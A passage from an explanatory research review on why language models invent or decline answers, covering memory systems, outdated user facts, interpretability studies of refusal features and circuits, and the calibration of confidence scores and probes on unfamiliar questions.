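| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 26% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 81% | 5% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
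| MemOS | 74% | 45% | 62% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 52% | 16% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% | 55% | 22% | 23% |

MemOS saved the most facts but also accepted more than half of the assistant's false remarks. Memobase ignored most of the false remarks but saved very little. In a longer version of the test, with much unrelated conversation added, MemOS ignored only 29% of the false remarks. A statement the assistant invents in one conversation can therefore be stored as a fact about the user and affect later conversations.

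The systems changed a fact to the wrong value for about 1% or less of the changes. They missed the change altogether much more often, from 37% of the time for MemOS to 94% for Memobase. Chen and colleagues warn that the low rate of wrong updates isn't evidence of reliability, because the systems had often failed to save the original fact and so had nothing to update.

The last column gives a rough idea of how often an assistant might ask needless questions. These systems left 18% to 35% of questions unanswered because a memory was missing. An assistant that then asked the user would often be asking for something the user had already told it. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so a newer model might do better with the same notes. Several of the researchers also helped create MemOS, which had the best overall results, so an independent comparison would be useful.

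Ha and colleagues traced errors on LoCoMo, an older set of long conversations. Of the errors in which a system answered when it should have abstained, they attributed 97.7% to the stage at which it saved its notes. For example, it might turn "my friend took ibuprofen and felt better" into a general claim that ibuprofen works for headaches. They attributed each error to the earliest stage that failed, so later stages may have failed too. The result suggests that a model may fail to abstain because a bad note makes the question look answerable.

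One remedy is to be stricter about what counts as a fact. The instructions in *DyadMem* (2026), another test of long-term memory, forbid saving the assistant's guesses or anything a question implies, so "Is my shoe broken?" must not produce a note that the shoe is broken. Ha and colleagues instead keep facts, events and advice in separate stores. Their system scored 89.5% for the accuracy of its notes on the HaluMem test, while none of the systems that Chen and colleagues could score on this measure reached 62%.

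### Facts about the user that have changed

A correct note about a user can become outdated without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that recommends a cycling route the following week has remembered the habit but failed to infer that the user can't cycle with the injury.

The researchers created 400 such cases with language models, had experts check them, and hid them in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. For each case, they asked one question about whether the old fact still held, one that assumed it did, and one that requested help that depended on the current situation, such as planning a commute. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question, and some found the newer information but didn't use it in their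 advice.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one case, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A good assistant might ask, "Have you moved?" A test that rewards rejecting the old fact can lead a model to replace one unsupported assumption with another.

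Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that penalises the use of outdated or deleted facts:

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that appear in the answer, F is the share of outdated facts that the answer leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated one. If it includes all four, P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so it scores 0.75. A test that checked only for the current facts would give it a perfect score.

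They applied this to simulated conversations with ten invented professionals over periods of up to three months. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models often reused facts that were no longer valid, and six memory systems helped only slightly. About a fifth of the simulated changes were deletions. If the user withdrew a fact for privacy, using it can be worse than giving outdated advice.

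### Why evidence from real conversations is scarce

All three memory tests use simulated users, so researchers have a complete record of what is true about each user. Real people may contradict themselves, share an account with a partner, or ask on behalf of a parent without saying so. The error rates therefore measure how systems handle scripted changes, and could be higher or lower in ordinary use.

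OpenAI has compared models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. With web browsing enabled, GPT-5 with reasoning gave 78% fewer replies containing a major factual error than o3. But the language model that graded the replies checked their claims on the web, where it could find, for example, a country's law on notice periods but not which country an anonymous tenant lived in or what the lease said.

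Privacy makes this difficult to fix. Real questions about health, money or family can identify people, so companies have good reason not to publish them for others to test. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare illness and a small town can together identify someone. Removing those details too protects the user, but the right answer may depend on them. Even in an unedited conversation, the user has often left out a relevant circumstance. To find out whether the answer was right, researchers would need permission to contact the user and ask.

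## What happens inside the network when it answers or declines?

When a model invents a birthplace, the reply alone doesn't show whether the network processed that question differently from one it could answer. Researchers can check by recording every number the network computes, which is possible for anyone with an open-weight model and for developers with their own. They have found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and others that precede a refusal.

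### How researchers read and change a network's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, about two thousand in a small model, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. This list is the model's internal state at that token. After the last layer, the state at the end of the question determines how the reply begins. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because many concepts share the same numbers.

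A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the state down into parts that are easier to interpret. A paint shop does something similar when it analyses a shade and finds mostly white, a little blue and a trace of black, out of dozens of possible pigments. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of "pigments", which researchers call features. Each has a fixed direction, which is itself a list of numbers, and the autoencoder approximates any state as a mixture:

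state ≈ constant + a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + …

Most of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero, and a feature is active when its amount is above zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing states badly and for using many features at once. It doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards from the text on which each one is active.

Steering means changing the mixture while the model is running:

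new state = state + α × direction

Here α sets how much of the feature to add. A feature that is often active before refusals might not cause them. But if adding it makes the model decline questions it would otherwise answer, the feature's direction can influence the reply.

### Names the model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. To find out which subjects each model had learned about, they took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled a subject known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels are probably wrong, since a model can guess details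 correctly about a subject it has never encountered.

They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that worked for all four kinds of subject, they ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four. The best known-name feature is active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", even though their words are common. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

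Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation, on ordinary web text, between these features and the probability the model gave each token. They checked this because famous titles are easier to complete, so the features might only have measured how predictable the words of a name are.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect refusals by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, while adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the researchers suggest that post-training reuses a mechanism for recognising names that developed during pretraining.

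The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. In Llama, adding the known-name feature didn't reduce refusals. The steering was also very strong, about twice the size of the state it changed. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B stated that Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't know, was born in Berlin. With steering at a strength of 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him, but at 500 it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. Such a large change shows what the feature can do when forced, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Altering the weights is better evidence about ordinary use, because it removes a signal the model was already producing.

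Ferrando and colleagues also found how the features probably act. When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers gather information at the last token of the name, and parts of later layers called attention heads copy the relevant detail to the end of the question. These heads take more information from known names than from unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature made them take less, even from a known name. The feature may therefore interfere with recall as well as encourage a refusal.

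When Gemma 2 2B was asked whether it was sure it knew a particular subject, "yes" was more probable than "no" even for subjects it did not know. Steering changed this only slightly. A user who asks a model "Are you sure?" may therefore learn less about what it knows than its internal state could reveal.

### Songs released after the cutoff

Ferrando and colleagues selected these features using subjects that had existed for years. They then tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which should not have been in the models' training data. The table shows the share of titles that activated each feature.

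| Model | Known-name feature | Unknown-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features respond in the right direction, and the agreement across three models makes chance an unlikely explanation. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-name feature was inactive on almost half of the new songs, and Gemma 2 9B treated about one in five as familiar. Many new songs share a title with an older song or use an everyday phrase, so some titles may have appeared in the training data, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem can arise when a user asks about a new company or product whose name was already in use.

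The check covers only the features and includes no questions about the songs, so it doesn't show how often the models invented a singer or declined to name one.

### When a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how features affect one another in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that the model declines by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known subjects become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model replies "Basketball". An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the known-subject features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

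The same error can occur without any interference. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper written by other people. Some of the known-subject features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined instead. Without any steering, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher at Anthropic.

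This helps explain why models invent references, which Kalai and Vempala's argument about one-off facts mostly leaves unexplained. In the Karpathy case, the model had learned enough to recognise the author but didn't produce one of his titles. His name triggered the features that suppressed the refusal, although the question required more specific knowledge. GPT-4's error about Trinity College in Sun and colleagues' tests could have the same cause.

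This account is incomplete. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that people need several hours to interpret each result. Some interventions also failed. Adding the features for unknown names didn't make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the steering had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have much effect. The Karpathy example is a single case, so it doesn't show how many invented answers arise this way.

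### Does this explain errors about famous people in the news?

If a familiar name suppresses refusals, new events involving famous people should be especially difficult for models. Suppose a well-known actor marries after a model's cutoff and a user asks whom she married. The model was trained on thousands of documents about her, so her name should strongly activate the known-subject features. It has also learned about her former partners and co-stars, any of whom would make a plausible answer. The model would be more likely to decline the same question about an unknown actor, although it lacks the answer in both cases. The same mechanism might have contributed to ChatGPT's false denial about Nicolás Maduro, whose name must have appeared very often in its training data.

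None of the studies in this section has tested this explanation. The songs were new subjects, whereas the actor is an old subject with a new fact, and Anthropic's Karpathy question wasn't about a recent event. To test the explanation directly, researchers would ask a model about events involving famous and obscure people, from before and after the cutoff, and record both the known-subject features and the replies. They would then suppress those features to see whether answers about recent events turned into refusals.

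Familiar names can't be the only influence on whether a model answers. Pęzik and colleagues found that some models decline nearly all questions about news after their cutoff, even though news usually involves some well-known people and places. A date in the question may be enough to prompt a refusal, and Kazei (2026) provides evidence of this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. He wrote 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema with the help of an AI research tool, and divided them into well-known facts, obscure facts from before the cutoff, and facts from after it. Nearly all the questions in the last group name a year. The table shows how many of each kind Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answered or declined.

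| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

All 147 refusals came from the last group, and they usually opened by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff. The model got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong but never declined one. Kazei concludes that the date triggered the refusals, rather than uncertainty about the particular fact. If so, leaving the year out of a question about a recent event would make an invented answer more likely, even from a model that seems cautious about the news.

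The dates in this test aren't entirely reliable. The listed dates place the answers to 107 questions in the last group before the stated cutoff, which may explain some of the 95 right answers. Kazei also didn't verify the reference answers for 400 questions in that group. A wrong reference answer can cause a right reply to be marked wrong, but it doesn't affect the number of refusals.

### A feature for refusals but none for invention

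Kazei trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, using the model's internal state just before the first word of the reply. He compared the probe with classifiers that had only information about the question, such as its words, length and subject. If those did equally well, the internal state might contain only a summary of the question. The probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was only 2 points, which could be chance.

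He then steered Qwen's state in the direction the probe had found, on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At the strongest setting, every reply began like a refusal, typically with "As", the first word of its usual phrase about its cutoff. But only 30% of the replies were refusals, and the rest answered the question. Making the model start with the usual opening word, without changing its internal state, produced about the same share of refusals. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, but the model can still go on to invent an answer.

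This result affects how much weight to give the earlier steering experiments, because Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. A reply that contained such a phrase and then gave an answer could have counted as a refusal.

Steering in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of the model's correct answers stayed correct. Suppressing a refusal led the model to make up an answer rather than give a correct one it had held back, just as Claude did when it said Michael Batkin played chess.

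Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to find one feature that was active in every refusal and made the word "As" more likely. Adding this feature alone made a refusal opening the most probable first token for all 30 wrong answers. He searched all 32,768 features for one that similarly marked invented answers and found none. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. He suggests that the model invents an answer the same way it normally answers a question, but without the fact it needs. This fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that a model generates true and false statements from the same kind of predictions.

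However, the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these states, and Kazei applied it to a single layer. A marker of invention could be in the other half or elsewhere in the network. It could also appear later, once the model starts writing the invented name or date.

Kazei also disputes that declining is always the default. Qwen3-1.7B usually answers, and declines only when something such as a date prompts it to, which is the reverse of Anthropic's account of Claude. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude. It declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it didn't answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, since Meta describes a stage that taught Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

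He states that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar, but Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from Gemma 2's report about reducing hallucinations with training data that encourages refusals. He also says that Gemma, like Claude, declines by default. Ferrando and colleagues' results don't establish this, and Gemma's unprompted answer about Barnhorst's birthplace is evidence against it. The comparison between Qwen and Claude is clearer and suggests that developers can give models different defaults. A mechanism found in one model may therefore not explain how another behaves.

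### How close a model comes to declining

A model that answers may have come close to declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure how close from the scores a model gives to every possible first token. It converts these scores into probabilities before it writes anything. The researchers compare the highest score on each side:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token

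Seventeen tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", count as declining, and every other token counts as the start of an answer. The margin is the logit of the most probable answering token minus that of the most probable declining token, so the model leans towards answering when the margin is above zero. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, which means the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top declining one. On average, the sign of the margin matched whether a model went on to answer or decline for 97.6% of questions.

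The researchers tested ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The first contains questions that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems and future events. The second and third supply text with each question, but in the unanswerable cases the text lacks the necessary information. Questions in the third collection require several documents to answer, and the researchers used versions with one document missing.

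The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Its mean AUROC was 0.81, which means that if we pick one question of each kind at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. But the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but would also lead the models to decline more answerable questions, and they already leaned towards declining about 32% of those.

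### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues divided the margin among the network's components to find out how it arises. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block that processes the result. The final state is the sum of these components' outputs, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. For example, if early components add 6 points in favour of answering and later ones subtract 4, the margin is 2 and the model answers.

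The researchers put an adjustable gate on every component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to close all the gates and, separately, pressure to open them all. They labelled a component as promoting commitment to an answer if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. A median of 5% of components met either test. The researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit.

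The components that promote commitment tend to come earlier. For unanswerable questions, the total rose towards answering through the first 80% of the network's depth, whether the model went on to answer or decline. It then fell steeply for the questions the model declined. For those it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the depth, then fell too little and too late to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models invent answers when late signals to abstain are too weak to reverse the earlier build-up towards answering.

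Moderately amplifying the abstention components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from about 30% to 20%, but increased the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers. By contrast, amplifying the commitment components could almost eliminate refusals of answerable questions.

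When the researchers removed the commitment components, the models answered more of the questions they had previously declined, the opposite of what one would expect. The margin also became worse at separating the two kinds of question. These components apparently help the model detect when an answer is possible, as well as push it to give one. The account of early commitment and weak correction still fits the timing and the amplification tests, but the names "commitment" and "abstention" simplify what the components do.

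The test questions also limit how far the 27% applies to live use. Nguyen and colleagues included questions about future events, which nobody can answer yet and which often signal this through words such as "will". They didn't specifically select questions whose answers appeared after a model's cutoff, and these can be harder to recognize because a question about last month's election can look exactly like one about an older election. They also excluded wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, so their results don't cover a model that invents an author for an obscure but real book.

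### Missing knowledge or a failure to act on a signal

Nguyen and colleagues call invention a failure of control, meaning that the network contains a signal that it should abstain but answers anyway. A failure of knowledge is the absence of the fact itself. When a model invents an answer about a fact it never learned, the missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it failed to decline. If the network already contains a usable signal, developers could reduce invention by making better use of it, without teaching the model more facts.

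The best evidence for a control failure is that researchers can extract a better decision from the network than the model itself makes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. Its judgment about whether to answer was correct 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it declined fewer answerable questions. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components did no better than the margin. The model seems to lose some useful information when it combines these contributions to choose its first word.

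But the signal may reflect the question's wording rather than what the model has learned. Any network that processes a question about the year 2100 will represent the year somewhere, and a classifier can use that to predict that the question has no answer. The main comparisons in Nguyen and colleagues' paper don't include a classifier given only the question, which is the check Kazei argues for. The poor result with random components makes it less likely that wording explains the whole gain, but doesn't rule it out.

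When Kazei applied his check to obscure facts from before the cutoff, the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B was no better than the question alone at predicting whether an answer would be right. He used only 153 questions, so he could have missed a weak signal. On PopQA, a larger public set of factual questions, the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness about 25 percentage points better than the question alone, compared with 4 points for Qwen. A failure of control, in which a model has a sign that its answer will be wrong but doesn't act on it, is therefore a more plausible explanation for Llama than for Qwen. Researchers have also tried to turn such internal signals into confidence scores.

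The Karpathy error doesn't fit neatly into either category. Claude acted on a signal, since the recognised name suppressed its refusal, but the signal was about the person and not the requested fact. Following that signal more closely would not help. The model would need a signal that responds to the combination of the person and the fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that may be an example. It is active at the end of the question and distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active in ordinary text, for example on statements that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

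When a fact has changed since training, such as the latest Olympic host city, the network may produce no sign of ignorance, because both the subject and the old answer are familiar. None of these experiments isolates such cases, but a feature that detects unknown names would have no unknown name to detect. The model would need to connect the question with the date and with the possibility that the answer has changed.

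## Do a model's confidence estimates hold on unfamiliar questions?

A developer who uses a confidence score to decide when a chatbot should answer has to choose the threshold using questions with known answers, but users may ask about quite different things. A score that works well on the developer's questions can be misleading on the users' questions, even though the model hasn't changed.

### The same confidence, a different mix

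Suppose a model gets 5% of well-covered facts wrong and 90% of poorly covered ones. If 80 of every 100 questions concern well-covered facts, it answers 76 of those correctly and 2 of the other 20, for an accuracy of 78%. If it reports 78% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on these questions. But if half the questions concern poorly covered facts, its accuracy falls to 52.5%, and the same reported confidence is 25.5 percentage points too high. Because the score is the same for every answer, it also can't help anyone choose which answers to withhold.

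A signal that perfectly separated the two groups would let the model assign 95% confidence to its answers on well-covered facts and 10% to the rest. These estimates would be calibrated on any mix of the two. If the model answered only when its confidence was above 50%, the shift would reduce the number of questions it answered from 80 to 50, but 5% of its answers would be wrong in both cases.

Real signals separate poorly covered facts from well-covered ones imperfectly. Suppose a filter withholds 80% of answers about poorly covered facts and 10% of answers about well-covered ones, and within each group it is as likely to withhold a right answer as a wrong one.

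| | 80/20 mix | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 76% | 55% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 7.2% | 11.25% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 9.5% | 20.5% |

The filter still helps on the second mix, where 47.5% of answers would be wrong without it. But a developer who measured an error rate below 10% before release would see that rate double afterward.

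All of this assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, which isn't true when facts change. Tokyo's role as an Olympic host is well covered, so even the perfect signal would give 95% confidence to the outdated answer that Tokyo was the latest host.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. This can be low even when the answer is correct, because the probability is split among several correct wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". On an unfamiliar question, the model may also give a wrong name a high probability because it has learned that the name usually appears in that kind of sentence.

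Users who can't see these probabilities can still ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that number as text, so it may reflect how confident people usually sound about such questions. If the model gives about the same percentage for familiar and unfamiliar subjects, its stated confidence will fail in the same way as the flat 78%.

Another approach, like the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, checks whether repeated answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2023, now usually called semantic entropy. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the procedure, a second model compares the sampled answers and groups two together only if each implies the other. The software then adds up the probability of the answers in each group, p, and calculates:

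semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each date formed its own group. With equal weights, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers. If a model answers the question about the latest Olympic host with "Tokyo" three times or "Paris" three times, the entropy is zero in both cases. Agreement between samples therefore can't show whether a repeated answer is current or outdated.

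Invented answers to the same question can also agree with each other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers too little even when they are uncertain. *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with high certainty at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A lower temperature makes the model's choice of each token less random.

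A model can also judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score. This worked better when the prompt also contained five of the model's own attempts. But the scores were well calibrated only when the prompt included solved examples from the same test as the question. Developers won't have such examples for kinds of questions they didn't expect. The model also judges the answer with the same weights that produced it, so it may give an outdated fact as its answer and then rate it true.

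The last option is to train a probe on the model's internal state to predict whether its answer is right. A probe can use information that doesn't appear in the reply, but it has to learn from labelled examples, and the pattern it learns may not hold for other questions.

### Early tests on new material

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues tested token probabilities on BERT, a small model by today's standards. They had trained it to find answers in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but only 45% of the time on questions from other datasets. A system that accepts any answer with a probability of at least 0.6 would therefore accept both groups of answers, despite their very different risks of error.

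They then trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict the model's errors from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training examples came from the familiar dataset and one unfamiliar dataset. Half the test questions were familiar, and the other half came from a different unfamiliar dataset that the calibrator had never seen.

| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
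|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar data only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator that also saw some unfamiliar data | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ordering of the answers | 75% | 67% |

The calibrator helped, but its results were still far from the best possible. Its advantage almost disappeared when all the questions were familiar or all were unfamiliar. The model's probabilities ranked answers reasonably well within each kind, but the same probability corresponded to a different chance of being correct for each kind. The calibrator also helped more when its unfamiliar examples resembled those in the test. None of the other datasets helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps. The coverage figures use the threshold that gives the desired accuracy on the test questions, which a developer can't find without knowing the answers.

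Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model could predict, before answering a question, how likely it was to be right. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model to predict the share that would be correct. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". The table shows how well P(IK) separated the questions their largest model could answer from those it couldn't, measured as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

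| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The skill carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to stories. Training on more tasks also helped with the word problems, which neither model had been trained on. But calibration on new tasks was often poor. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident about the word problems, so a developer can't correct for unfamiliar questions by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

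P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is in general. To check, the researchers compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about 46% to 48% on the questions that only it could answer, and 41% on those that only the other could. P(IK) therefore depended slightly on what each model itself knew. General difficulty would be a poor guide to questions about recent news, because an easy question can be impossible for a model whose training data ends before the event.

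### Probes on new datasets

Researchers have since trained many probes to predict errors, but disagree about how well the probes transfer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and made the training data progressively less like the test data. They scored each probe on how well it identified the worst answers to withhold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows results for short answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

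| Training data | Probe on middle-layer states | Two-layer probe on attention patterns | Sequence probability, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many datasets, but not the test one | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

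The two probes looked equally good on their own dataset, but one became worse than chance on others. Only one of the eleven supervised methods beat plain sequence probability on unfamiliar data, and only in one setting. The last column stays the same because sequence probability has no training data to change, so it doesn't show that this score is reliable on live questions. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, and nearly all the probes were close to chance outside their own dataset.

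The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers decided which answers were right. They mainly used an automatic score for factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the middle-layer probe did better, though it still fell from 0.68 to 0.45 in the hardest setting.

Stacey and colleagues also found that probes trained separately on each dataset could still do well. This means the internal states contain information about errors, but it is encoded differently from one dataset to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that probes for different tasks generally rely on different directions in the internal state.

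By contrast, *DRIFT* (2026) reports strong transfer between four datasets and suggests that developers could train one detector and use it for varied questions. The study fixed the layer in advance instead of adjusting it to suit each new dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth but failed on some kinds of lying. One probe trained on every domain did well on all of them.

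These results can all be correct if the datasets in the positive studies have more in common than those in the negative studies. Stacey and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that 54% of papers tested only one kind of shift. Training on every domain works, which suggests that a shared signal exists, but a developer may need examples from each domain to find it, and nobody has examples for events that haven't happened yet.

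Adjusting a probe's scores after training can't always make up for poor training data. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a passage answered a question. For some probes, they deleted the passages from the unanswerable examples. They then calibrated all the probes on the same complete examples, but the probes trained with passages missing were still worse at ranking new answerable cases above unanswerable ones. Recalibration can lower an inflated 90% to 60%, but it can't move a right answer above a wrong one that scored higher.

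### Stated confidence on local and rare facts

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested separately how a change of language and a change of subject affect the accuracy of models' stated confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered English trivia questions, Marathi translations of them, and 201 new questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had reported before the models' cutoffs. Each model stated its confidence as a percentage before answering and again after seeing its answer. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

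| Model and time of estimate | English trivia | Trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translation made little difference for GPT-5.4 and a modest difference for Claude, but both models did much worse on local questions. On those questions, the estimates they made before answering also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. Lowering every percentage therefore wouldn't have shown a user which answers to doubt.

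Kale cautions that locality alone may not explain the gap, because the two Marathi sets also differ in other ways. Some local questions may also be ambiguous. One asks which city the politician Bachchu Kadu was visiting in 2023, but a politician may visit many cities in a year.

Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by type. Confidence was highest for answers containing invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. This may be partly because his definition of that category required the model to answer confidently. However, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that stated signals were the worst at detecting what it calls confabulations, while internal signals were the best of those that measure uncertainty.

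Stated confidence can still be useful on rare facts. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. With no special instructions, the model answered almost everything and got 53% of its answers wrong. When the researchers kept only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong. This threshold removed about two-thirds of the errors, along with 18% of the right answers. The researchers ranked answers within one dataset, so they didn't test whether the same threshold would work on another.

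### Confidence in facts that changed after the cutoff

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores on facts that change over time. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners, and put them to six models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. For example, when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its training data ended in 2022, instead of Josh Shapiro.

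Token probability, semantic entropy and existing probes were almost useless for detecting which facts had changed since a model's cutoff, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A filter set at the 80th percentile of token entropy let through 55% of the outdated answers. The models were more confident in 31% of the outdated answers than in a typical correct one.

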